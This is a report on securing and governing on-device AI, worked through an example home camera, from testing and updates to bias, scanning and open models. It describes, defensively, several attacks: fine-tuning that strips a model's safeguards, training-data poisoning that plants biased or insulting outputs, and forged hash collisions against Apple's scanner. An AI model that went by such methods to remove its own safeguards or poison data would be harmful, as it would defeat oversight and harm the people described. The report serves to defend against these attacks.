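Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards working after someone deliberately fine-tunes it to remove them. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported that their protection withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues then found that small changes to the attack could defeat such protections.

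An owner who wants a model without safeguards can often download one, so tamper resistance would do little to prevent misuse of the example camera. Tamper resistance might help an owner who fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose and wants to keep its refusals. This is easier than stopping an attacker, but the manufacturer would still have to test whether the method works.

### Who tests, when and where

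Wingarz and colleagues write that it is "completely unclear" when and where to run safety tests at the edge and who should be responsible for them. Much of this uncertainty disappears if everyone who changes the model then tests it.

| Stage | What can change the answers | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the original model | Training data and safety training | Supplier |
| Compression | Rounding or pruning | Whoever makes the compressed copy |
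| Building the camera | Instructions, filters and available functions | Manufacturer |
| Software update | New weights, inference engine or cache format | Manufacturer, before sending the update |
| Fine-tuning at home | The owner's examples | The camera itself, with prompts from the manufacturer |

This rule is harder to follow when a developer uses a model built into the operating system. In *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer asked whether the built-in model differs between devices with the same software version. Without that information, developers cannot know how many models to test. Phone makers could help by giving each build of the model a version number that apps can read and by announcing changes in advance.

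Fine-tuning at home is the hardest stage to check, because 10,000 owners could create 10,000 different models. The manufacturer cannot test them all without collecting private models, but each camera could test its own. A test of 500 prompts, with answers of up to 60 tokens generated at ten tokens a second, would take at most 50 minutes and could run overnight.

The camera would still need a way to judge the answers. Kadadekar proposes checking how refusals begin, because unsafe copies tended to replace their standard opening phrases with more varied ones. His score flagged all ten hidden or borderline dangers and classed 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. However, he set its thresholds on the same copies, so the manufacturer would have to recalibrate it for its own model. If the score rises after an owner's fine-tuning, the camera can return to the signed version and show the owner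 the reason. The answers do not have to leave the camera, which matters because even the answer to a standard test prompt might repeat something from the owner's data.

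## Updating, monitoring and retiring devices

Tests before release cover the camera as it leaves the factory. It may hang outside a house for ten years while the manufacturer replaces its software, the street in front of it changes and researchers find flaws in its components. The manufacturer has to keep every camera safe until its owner unplugs it.

### Knowing what is inside

Much of the example camera's software comes from other companies, including the language model, the inference engine and the accelerator's driver. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends vetting third-party software and pretrained models before deployment by reviewing the supplier, searching for known vulnerabilities and checking each file's fingerprint or signature. A matching fingerprint proves that the manufacturer has the file the supplier released, but not that the file is harmless.

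Some model formats can contain program code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. The manufacturer should therefore prefer formats that hold only numbers, and open every new model first on an isolated computer. An attempt to contact an unknown address during loading is a warning sign. The manufacturer should also identify each model by a fingerprint computed from its file, because someone else can take over a model's name. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks re-registered names of deleted accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Software that fetched a model by its old name then received the researchers' file.

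A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises operators of critical infrastructure to ask their vendors for one. According to the guidance, the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. Those contents would cover the inference engine but could leave out how the model was made. The Canadian Centre also wants a model bill of materials, which records where AI components came from. For the camera's language model, it could name the public model it started from, the data used for fine-tuning, the compression method and the fingerprint of the final file.

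If someone discloses a flaw in, say, version 2.3 of the inference engine, the manufacturer can use an accurate list to find the affected cameras in minutes. Otherwise, engineers have to take old releases apart while attackers are already looking for vulnerable cameras.

### Sending an update safely

*A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recommends signing and versioning every release and verifying it during installation. A signature alone does not prevent a rollback attack. Suppose version 7 of the camera's software has a flaw that version 8 repairs. An attacker who kept a copy of version 7 can offer it to a camera, and the signature on that copy is still valid. The camera therefore needs a minimum version number, stored in hardware that lets the number rise but never fall.

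The manufacturer may have a good reason to return to an earlier version, however, for example if the vision model in version 8 misses people. It can allow time for this by waiting a few weeks before raising the minimum version. If the problem appears after that, the manufacturer can release the old vision model with the security repair as version 9, because the model and the code around it are separate files.

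Cherappa and colleagues point to The Update Framework (TUF), a design for update systems that limits the damage from stolen keys. In TUF, one key signs the files, another signs a list of the versions that belong together, and a third signs a statement of which list is current. That statement expires quickly, so an attacker who blocks updates cannot keep a camera on an old version unnoticed. Someone who steals only the key for this statement cannot sign a malicious model. A root key, which the manufacturer keeps offline, can be used to replace the other keys.

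The list of matching versions matters for AI because files that work well separately can fail together, even when every file has a valid signature and the code has no bugs. If a new vision model scores people at 0.65 on average where the old one scored them at 0.85, an alert threshold of 0.6 that suited the old model will suppress many alerts from the new one.

The camera can download an update into a second storage area, restart from it and process its stored test pictures. If the answers are wrong or the camera does not start, it automatically returns to the old version. A spare copy of the language model takes up 1.5 gigabytes on each camera, and sending a new one to the whole fleet requires transferring 15 terabytes.

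Cherappa and colleagues also recommend a staged rollout, starting with a small "canary" group. Suppose an update breaks one camera in 200. If 100 cameras receive it first, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. With 1,000 cameras it is over 99 per cent. A sensible schedule for a fleet of 10,000 might be 100 cameras, then 1,000, then the rest. The fault would disable about five or six cameras before the final stage, compared with 50 if the whole fleet were updated at once.

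Unlike a crash, a model's failure to detect people produces no error message, so the manufacturer has to compare the number of alerts with that from a group of devices still running the old version. Suppose 100 cameras normally send 20 alerts each a day, and the new model misses 5 per cent of the people the old one would have detected. The group then sends 1,900 alerts a day instead of 2,000. The difference between two such groups varies by about 63 a day through chance alone, so one day of data is weak evidence. After a week, the shortfall is 700 and the chance variation only about 167. This assumes that the manufacturer has allowed for differences between households, and a week of data from July still doesn't show how well the model works in snow.

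### Why learning systems are harder to maintain

Wingarz and colleagues list evolving services as an open challenge. They write that code alone determines how conventional software behaves, whereas an AI service also changes with its training data. This is a slight simplification, since settings and inputs affect ordinary programs too. But an engineer can usually fix a bug in ordinary code by correcting the faulty line. A vision model that overlooks people with umbrellas has no such line, so the engineer has to collect pictures, retrain the model and check that it has not become worse at something else.

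A model can also become less accurate through drift, even if its file stays the same. In data drift, the inputs change, as when people wear thick coats in winter or the council installs a new street light. In concept drift, the right answer changes. If couriers start leaving reusable crates instead of cardboard boxes, a crate on the doorstep should count as a parcel, but the model learned otherwise. CISA gives an industrial example, in which a factory changes its production process and its model becomes less reliable.

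The manufacturer can look for drift by comparing the camera's scores with those from a period when it worked well. Analysts often use the population stability index,

*D* = Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *bᵢ*),

where *bᵢ* is the share of scores in range *i* during the earlier period and *aᵢ* is the share now. Suppose 10 per cent of detections used to have low scores, 30 per cent medium and 60 per cent high, and the shares are now 20, 40 and 40 per cent. The index is 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.18. Banks, which use it to monitor credit models, commonly investigate above 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a serious shift. The index does not show whether the answers are wrong, and it leaves out people whom the model never detected. Owners' corrections and occasional staged visits are better evidence of accuracy, though there will be far fewer of them.

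Wingarz and colleagues add that many model versions may coexist, and that different organisations may be responsible for them. Three hardware revisions, four software versions, three vision models and two language models allow 72 combinations, with an average of 139 cameras each. A level of alerts or energy use that is normal for one combination may be abnormal for another, and 139 cameras provide little data for learning what is normal. The manufacturer can limit the number of combinations by withdrawing old versions quickly, but fine-tuning at home increases it.

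### Finding one bad camera among 10,000

The Canadian Centre recommends collecting ordinary security data, such as logins and network connections, together with the number of inferences, their confidence and their delay. The camera should store these records when it is offline and send them later. It should also sign them, although a signature does not prove that the records are true if an attacker controls the camera.

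Suppose a system monitoring 10,000 cameras wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the healthy ones each day, producing about 10 false alerts. If one camera is compromised and the system has a 90 per cent chance of flagging it, staff receive about 11 alerts that day, of which at most one is real. If one camera is compromised each month, only about 1 alert in 330 is real, and staff may well stop investigating them. CISA tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warns that alarm errors distract people and lead to further mistakes.

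A second check can remove most false alerts. The server could ask each flagged camera for a fresh attestation report and its answers to test pictures it has not seen before. Suppose 2 per cent of healthy cameras fail this check, perhaps because of a poor connection, and 80 per cent of compromised ones do. The table shows the average result for a day with one compromised camera.

| Monitoring | Compromised cameras flagged | Healthy cameras flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
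|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.90 | 10 | 8% |
| Two independent checks | 0.72 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Two checks, half of the false alerts with a shared cause | 0.72 | 5.1 | 12% |

With one compromised camera a month, the two independent checks raise the share of alerts that are real from 1 in 330 to about 1 in 9, but they also miss 28 per cent of compromised cameras instead of 10 per cent. The checks should measure different things, as the last row shows. If a faulty update both alters a camera's scores and spoils its answers to the test pictures, the second check confirms the false alert.

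An attack on many cameras is easier to detect than an attack on a few. If false alerts occur independently and average 10 a day, 30 or more will occur in a day by chance about once in four million days. A storm or a bad update could also cause that many, so staff should check where the cameras are and which version they run before concluding that someone has attacked the fleet.

### Isolating and repairing a camera

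The Canadian Centre suggests containing a device automatically when it crosses a defined threshold, and wants local protections to work without the cloud. For the camera, containment could mean blocking every connection except those to the owner's phone and a repair server. The manufacturer should also exclude the camera from shared training and revoke its credentials.

Automatic containment after a single check would cut off 3,650 healthy cameras a year, more than a third of the fleet. Requiring two independent checks would reduce that to 73. Automatic containment also lets a burglar get a camera isolated by making it look suspicious, so a contained camera should keep sending motion alerts. A failed integrity check justifies immediate isolation, while a strange pattern of scores may justify only leaving the camera out of the next training round.

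To repair a camera, the manufacturer reloads the signed software through a part of the start-up code that an intruder cannot change, then issues new keys. If the same symptoms return, the intruder probably still has a way in, or the hardware is faulty. Repairing the shared model is harder. Suppose a camera was compromised from day 40 and the manufacturer finds out on day 60. The safest course is to return to the shared model from day 39 and repeat the later rounds without that camera, which requires saved models and a record of which cameras took part in each round. Cherappa and colleagues count auditable retraining among the basic tasks of AI security for similar reasons. With secure aggregation, the server had no access to the camera's individual updates, so it cannot simply subtract them.

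### What went wrong in recent incidents

Published cases from 2025 mostly involve mistakes that security engineers have known about for decades. In September, IEEE Spectrum reported a flaw that the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared a built-in key for setting up their wireless connection, and someone within Bluetooth range could use the set-up process to take full control. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. Exploiting the flaw did not require fooling any model, and a separate key for each robot would have removed part of the problem.

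In December, 404 Media reported that Flock, an American surveillance company, had left at least 60 of its AI cameras exposed on the internet. The cameras can zoom in on people automatically. Anyone online could watch live video, download recordings and change settings without a password. Flock called the cause a limited misconfiguration. Checking each camera from outside the company's network would have revealed the problem.

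Local language models have the same weakness when owners carelessly connect them to the internet. In 2025, Cisco Talos, a security research group, searched the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. It found more than 1,100 exposed servers, about a fifth of which had models that strangers could use. A stranger could use up the owner's computing power or, on some servers, replace the model. Talos did not establish how many servers had been misused in these ways.

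Waymo recalled more than 3,000 driverless cars in December 2025 because of a fault in the driving system's behaviour, not an attack. The cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had installed an update meant to prevent them. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the fault came from a learned model or from programmed rules, but in either case, installing the update successfully did not prove that it had fixed the fault.

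None of these four cases was an attack on a model, which supports the decision to deal with passwords and network access first. But they do not show that attacks on models are rare in general. Exposed servers are easy to count remotely, while a burglar who wears a patterned jacket to fool a camera's detection model leaves no entry in a log.

### Fail-safes that do not depend on the AI

The Canadian Centre tells organisations to find every point where edge AI interacts with physical equipment, determine the worst outcome there and confirm that a fallback works without the AI. Its examples include emergency stops and spring-return valves, which move to a safe position when they lose power. If an attacker raised the pressure at which an alarm goes off, a mechanical relief valve would still open at the pressure its maker set.

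Whether two safeguards fail independently matters more than how reliable either one is. Suppose an AI system misses one dangerous situation in 1,000 and a mechanical stop fails in one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in one dangerous situation in 10 million. But if they share a power supply, and a fault in it disables both in one situation in 100,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often.

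A second AI model is a poor substitute for override controls that do not depend on the AI. Kurshan and colleagues propose that their extra chip layer switch to a backup model when it detects an attack on the main one. This could keep a service running, but the detector and the backup may share the main model's weaknesses or drift in the same way. The Canadian Centre requires independent override controls and regular tests of them.

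CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control. A factory might switch when the model's predictions differ from a plain sensor reading by more than 5 per cent for a minute. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the industrial network to an external AI system, so that the system has no permanent access to the network. It warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, so they need to practise manual operation regularly. The safe state also depends on the device, since a robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a drone that stops its motors will fall and could injure people below.

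### Retiring a camera

A discarded camera still contains models, keys and perhaps footage. The Canadian Centre recommends a formal procedure that includes secure wiping, verification, documentation and withdrawal of the device's credentials. If the camera encrypts its storage, it can destroy the key instead of overwriting every file. This method, called cryptographic erasure, makes gigabytes of data unreadable instantly, but only if no other copy of the key exists. It therefore doesn't work if the whole fleet shares one key. For highly sensitive data, the Centre recommends destroying the storage physically.

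The manufacturer can check whether erasure worked by buying used cameras and trying to read their data. A retired camera that can still log in is another sign of failure. The Centre warns about such orphaned accounts and also asks for remote wiping of lost or stolen devices. A thief can prevent remote wiping by keeping the camera offline, so the manufacturer should revoke its server access immediately, without waiting for confirmation of the wipe. Erasing the camera does not remove what the shared vision model learned from its pictures, or any recordings in a cloud account.

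### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of products with digital elements, including connected cameras and their software. Its main duties will apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026. They must report vulnerabilities that an attacker is currently exploiting and incidents that severely affect a product's security, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

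Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its devices must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it. The final report is due within 14 days of a repair becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that the manufacturer must inform affected users.

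Reports go through a single website run by ENISA. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the first version has no interface for automatic reports, so someone has to fill in a form. The manufacturer also has to choose the right national response team, usually the one in the country where it makes its main product security decisions. If it chooses the wrong one, it may have to resubmit the report. It should identify the right team before an incident, because the 24-hour deadline leaves little time for legal research.

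The reporting duty also covers cameras sold before the law took effect. Law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* cites European Commission guidance that reporting continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. But the duty to repair vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. Under Article 13 of the regulation, the support period must be at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

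These support rules do not apply to the 10,000 cameras already sold unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. An ordinary security repair would normally not count as a substantial modification, but a new function that lets the language model unlock the front door might, because it changes the product's purpose and adds new risks. An owner who wants guaranteed support should therefore check the promised end date rather than rely on the law.

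The consequences for a manufacturer that fails to report now are less clear. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) describes the duty as already enforceable. ComplexDiscovery, a site on legal technology and security, points out that the article on penalties does not take effect early, so its fines would apply only from 11 December 2027. The dates in the regulation support this reading, but a manufacturer that ignores the duty until then would leave its customers exposed.

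The law fits software flaws better than faults in a model. A camera that becomes less accurate in winter has no exploited vulnerability for the manufacturer to report. A jacket that reliably hides burglars from the camera is harder to classify, because the regulation defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. CISA suggests closing part of this gap with contracts that require AI vendors to disclose ordinary vulnerabilities and also to tell customers when they find signs that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

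### Standards for a mixed fleet

Wingarz and colleagues call for common communication protocols and model formats so that systems on different hardware can work together. A common format would let the manufacturer replace a supplier without rebuilding every camera, and one monitoring tool could read reports from all of them. But each accelerator would still compile the model in its own way, so a test on one chip would still not be valid for another. A common format would also mean that attackers had only one format to learn.

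Security standards for AI describe what an organisation should do and leave most technical choices open. CISA lists three documents from ETSI, a European standards body. TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI, TR 104 128 explains how to meet them, and TR 104 048 covers the supply of training data. The baseline applies to a system from design to disposal, and under it developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again. ETSI has since turned the baseline into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The Canadian Centre also refers to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate for that standard is evidence about the manufacturer's procedures, but does not show that a particular camera resists attack.

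Industrial devices have fewer suitable standards. CISA writes that international AI standards mostly suit office and data-centre systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety requirements for critical equipment. Cherappa and colleagues add that researchers still lack standard benchmarks for realistic attacks on edge AI. Without them, two manufacturers can both claim to have tested their cameras against manipulated inputs, even if one tried faint pixel changes on a server and the other filmed printed patterns at a front door. A buyer comparing the cameras should ask which attacks each manufacturer tried, which exact build it tested and how many trials it ran.

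## Judging the effects on people and assigning responsibility

The manufacturer chose its technical tests by asking how the device might fail. To judge the effects on people, it has to start with everyone the camera records or whose life the device's answers can change, most of whom did not buy the device.

### Who is affected

| Group | Relationship to the camera | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chooses the settings and receives the alerts | Relies on it too much, or loses footage to an intruder |
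| Household members | Live with it, often without access to the settings | A partner or parent watches them |
| Bystanders | Pass by or visit without having agreed to anything | A false accusation, or a recording of a private conversation |
| Workers | Have to accept it to keep their job | Lost pay after a wrong alert |
| Patients | Depend on it for care | A missed fall or a late diagnosis |

For each group, the manufacturer should ask what its members gain, how they would find out about a mistake and who would listen to their complaint. A courier whom the camera wrongly describes as a burglar has no account with the manufacturer and may never see the description.

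Interviews with affected people have revealed harms that a technical threat model can miss. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke to a total of 89 survivors of domestic abuse and professionals who support them. The abusers often needed no technical skill because they owned the device or knew the password. Encryption does not stop an abuser who watches his wife through the camera's ordinary app. In *Bystanders' Privacy* (2020), Bernd, Abu-Salma and Frik interviewed nannies, who have little power to object to an employer's camera. *You, Me, and IoT* (2022), by Apthorpe and colleagues, combined 13 interviews with a survey of 508 people and found that some households felt closer because of their devices, while others argued about them. Studies like these identify kinds of harm but cannot show how common each one is.

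### Allocational and representational harm

Wingarz and colleagues adopt a distinction between two kinds of harm that biased systems cause. Allocational harm occurs when a system's output leads to an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs. Representational harm occurs when the output demeans or stereotypes a group, and its effects are often less immediate.

In 2021, Amazon delivery drivers told Vice about an allocational harm from the AI cameras that Amazon had put in their vans to detect unsafe driving. They said the system counted it against them when other cars cut in front of them, which lowered their scores and could cost them bonuses. Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48 per cent in a trial. Both claims can be true, because a system can make roads safer on average and still take money from a driver who did nothing wrong.

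A sensor can cause patients allocational harm before any model is involved. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared fingertip oxygen sensor readings with blood tests. When the sensor showed a reassuring 92 to 96 per cent, the true value was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 per cent for white patients. A watch that feeds such readings to an AI model could therefore more often fail to call for help for Black wearers, even if the model is perfect.

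An attacker can cause either kind of harm. Someone with the password to a shop's face-matching camera could add a rival's photograph to its list of banned customers, so that staff turn the rival away. An attacker could do the same to a whole group by poisoning the model's training so that it confuses the faces of people in that group. To cause representational harm, an attacker could poison a language model's fine-tuning examples so that it describes women in headscarves with an insult. The manufacturer can detect the first kind of harm by counting who gets which outcome, but it has to read the model's descriptions to find the second.

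### A face-matching camera at a shop door

Suppose a shop adds face matching to the example camera and gives it a list of 50 banned customers. The system wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 visitors from group A and 5 in 1,000 from group B to someone on the list, and each match triggers an alert.

If 8,000 of 10,000 visitors belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, the camera raises 8 false alerts about group A and 10 about group B. Group B makes up a fifth of the visitors but accounts for more than half of the false alerts. The shop could still advertise an error rate of 0.18 per cent. If two banned customers also come in and the camera recognises each with a probability of 0.9, only about 1 alert in 11 is correct.

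The shop can make this much worse without changing the model by adding more people to its list. If each face on the list adds the same independent chance of a false match, a list of 500 people raises the rates to about 1 and 5 per cent. Someone who resembles a banned customer also faces the same accusation on every visit, so the errors fall repeatedly on a few people.

Measured differences can be far larger than in this example. In December 2025, the UK's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the face-search software that British police used with their national database. At a low matching threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 9.9 per cent for women and 0.4 per cent for men, so even a figure for a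 whole ethnic group can hide a serious problem.

A higher threshold reduces the disparity but finds fewer suspects. The Guardian reported that police had raised the threshold and then reversed the decision after the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. A shop with a local camera faces the same choice, although the police software ran on servers and officers reviewed its results. A separate threshold for each group could equalise the false-match rates, but the camera would then have to classify every visitor by ethnicity.

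Large disparities are not inevitable. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to 100, but that some search algorithms showed no detectable difference. The shop should therefore ask for error rates by ethnicity and sex for the exact build it will use, since compression can change a model's errors more for some groups than others.

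The consequences of a false match depend on what staff do next. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face matching without reasonable safeguards. According to its complaint, employees followed or searched customers after false alerts, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. A shop that decides to use face matching should at least have an employee compare the two pictures before approaching anyone, and it should give customers a way to challenge a match.

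### What Recall keeps on the computer

Microsoft Recall shows how much a device can record without sending data anywhere. Zee News' *Seriously?* describes it as a Windows feature that takes a screenshot about every five seconds, stores it on the computer and uses local AI to make it searchable. At that rate, an eight-hour working day produces about 5,760 screenshots. On a computer with a 1-terabyte drive, Recall reserves 150 gigabytes for them by default.

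Microsoft announced Recall in 2024. Researchers soon found that a preview version did not adequately protect its searchable text from other programs on the same account. Microsoft delayed the feature, encrypted the data and made Recall opt-in before releasing it in April 2025. The University of Pennsylvania's information security office still urged administrators to disable it.

The changes mainly protect the computer's owner. A friend who sends a message that disappears after a day has not agreed to let the recipient's computer keep a picture of it. In 2025, the encrypted messenger Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default for this reason. This protects Signal's users, but the developer of every other app must decide whether to do the same. An abusive partner who knows the computer's PIN may also be able to search months of someone's activity.

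TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reports on Context Vault, an alternative to Recall that Microsoft was testing in October 2026. Users add material to it by hand, so it collects far less. They can still add a friend's message without asking the friend, but only deliberately.

Purpose is a separate issue from consent. A family might install the example camera to detect burglars, and the cleaner might agree to that. If the family later searches the footage to check when she arrived each morning, it uses the footage for a purpose she did not agree to. None of the footage has left the house, so a manufacturer's promise to process data locally does not address her objection. The manufacturer could help by designing the camera to delete footage after a few days and to limit searches to security alerts.

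### The dispute over scanning on phones

A phone can also examine its owner's photos on someone else's behalf. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would convert each photo into a short code, called a perceptual hash, that stays the same after small changes such as resizing. It would then compare the code with a list derived from the databases of child-protection organisations, but the result would not be readable on the phone.

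Apple could have inspected the matching pictures only after about 30 matches, because the system split a secret key into parts. With a threshold of two, for example, the key could be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each matching picture reveals one point on the line. One point is compatible with any key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. A threshold of 30 works the same way with a more complicated curve.

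The threshold of 30 matches protects people very well against accidental matches. If one harmless picture in a million matches by accident, someone with 100,000 pictures has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30. The threshold is less effective against deliberate attacks. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing model from Apple's software and produced different pictures with the same code. An attacker could have sent 30 such pictures to a victim, although Apple planned a second, secret check on its servers and a review by employees.

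*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) makes a broader objection, arguing that scanning on the device is a form of bulk interception because it searches everyone's data without suspicion. The owner cannot see what the list contains, and a government could demand that political images be added. Better hashing does not answer this objection, which concerns who controls the list. Tsai reported in December 2022 that Apple had abandoned its plan, and he links to that report in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). In 2023 Apple raised a similar concern, warning that scanning private data could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

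Defenders of scanning on devices start from the harm to children, whose abuse continues each time someone shares the pictures. Levy and Robinson, two British intelligence officials, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that safeguards could make such scanning acceptable in many situations. For example, child-protection groups in several countries could jointly control the list of images to detect. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* presents blocking known images before upload as a way to stop their spread while protecting privacy. Such a check could block a picture without reporting the sender, so a false match would do less harm. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, the foundation's policy head considers it a mistake to search only individual suspects when the problem is so large.

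The two sides are often discussing different technologies. Matching known images can produce few accidental errors, but recognising new images or an adult's attempt to groom a child requires a model that classifies unfamiliar content. *Concerns of scientists and researchers*, an open letter of December 2026, expresses doubt that anyone can build a reliable system for this with error rates below a few per cent. Even with an error rate of 1 per cent, a system that checked a million pictures, 100 of them illegal, would wrongly flag about 10,000. If it found 95 of the illegal ones, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged pictures would be illegal.

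The objection about control applies to both technologies. It helps to ask who learns the result and whether the owner can refuse.

| System | What it examines | Who learns the result | How the owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCore, as Guyomard and colleagues describe it | Pictures in Google Messages | The phone's user | An adult can turn the warnings off |
| Recall | Most of what appears on the screen | Anyone who can unlock it | Leave it off |
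| Apple's 2021 plan | Pictures on their way to iCloud | Apple, after about 30 matches | Stop using iCloud for photographs |

### The EU's position in December 2026

The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order the scanning even of end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In practice, scanning these messages requires access to the sender's or recipient's device. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reports that both the European Parliament and the member states rejected this part of the proposal.

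Until 3 April 2028, interim rules let providers voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lawmakers accept that even voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users. They call for complaint procedures, published error rates and deletion of the data within 12 months. Published error rates would give both sides better evidence than they have now.

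The permanent rules were still under negotiation on 2 December. Parliament wanted searches aimed at specific suspects, while at least nine governments wanted providers to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming. The two sides had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, also on netzpolitik.org, reports that a leaked proposal from the Irish Council presidency would remove the express protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could permit scanning on devices. The change would remove a clear legal barrier to scanning, though it would not oblige any provider to scan.

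Negotiators hoped to finish the talks on 8 December. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation considered children's safety at risk without a prompt agreement. If the talks failed, voluntary scanning would continue under the interim rules. However, those rules are temporary, and when an earlier set lapsed in April 2026, lawmakers did not replace it until July.

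### Who controls a local system?

Wingarz and colleagues argue that AI tends towards monopoly because large companies have the data and resources to train models. They also argue that users who send data to these companies lose data sovereignty, which is control over who may use the data and under which rules. They suggest that edge AI can mitigate both problems, but they do not measure market power or user control.

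The example camera supports only part of this claim. Its footage stays in the home, so the owner has more control over the raw data. But if the cameras train the vision model together, the manufacturer gets a better model from 10,000 households without paying them or giving them a say in its use. Other companies control most of the remaining parts.

| Part | Who controls it | What happens if that company withdraws |
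|---|---|---|
| Chip and accelerator driver | Chip maker | The camera works, but driver flaws may remain |
| Language model | Supplier | The installed copy works, but receives no improvements |
| Camera software and signing keys | Manufacturer | The camera works offline, but nobody else can sign a repair |
| Phone app | Manufacturer, through Apple's or Google's app store | The owner may lose alerts and settings |

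The markets for mobile operating systems and advanced phone processors are highly concentrated. The UK's competition authority found in 2025 that Apple's and Google's systems ran on 90 to 100 per cent of the country's mobile devices. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the most advanced phone processors for Apple, Qualcomm and others. Moving inference from a cloud provider to a phone therefore mainly changes which large companies the user depends on.

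In April 2022, the smart-home company Insteon shut down its servers without warning, and customers lost app and voice control. Switches in the home could still operate lights, because that function did not need the servers. A group of customers later bought the company and restored the service. A buyer can test for dependence on a manufacturer's servers by disconnecting a product from the internet for a day and noting what stops working. The test does not show who controls future updates, so the buyer should also ask whether the manufacturer will release its signing tools or source code if it closes.

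Governments can also exercise power through the supplier. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for iCloud backups to new British users, after newspapers reported that the UK government had demanded access to encrypted data. The protection available to these users changed even though their phones had not changed hands or moved to another country. An owner's sovereignty therefore depends on who can order a change to the software as well as on where the data are.

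### Models that nobody can withdraw

Users who download an open model, including those who intend harm, gain independence from its supplier, who cannot switch it off. Runway, which had helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, but copies remained on other sites and on private computers.

The Internet Watch Foundation has documented harm from image generators that run locally. In a 2023 report, its analysts examined 11,108 AI-generated images from a dark-web forum and judged 2,978 of them to be criminal under UK law. Some of the images showed real victims of past abuse. Offenders could make such images offline, without any provider noticing.

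*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the harm people can do with it beyond what they could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. By this measure, the camera's text model probably adds little risk, since anyone can already download similar ones, but a more realistic generator of pictures of children could add a great deal. A supplier cannot reverse the release of a model, so it has to judge the marginal risk before anyone downloads it.

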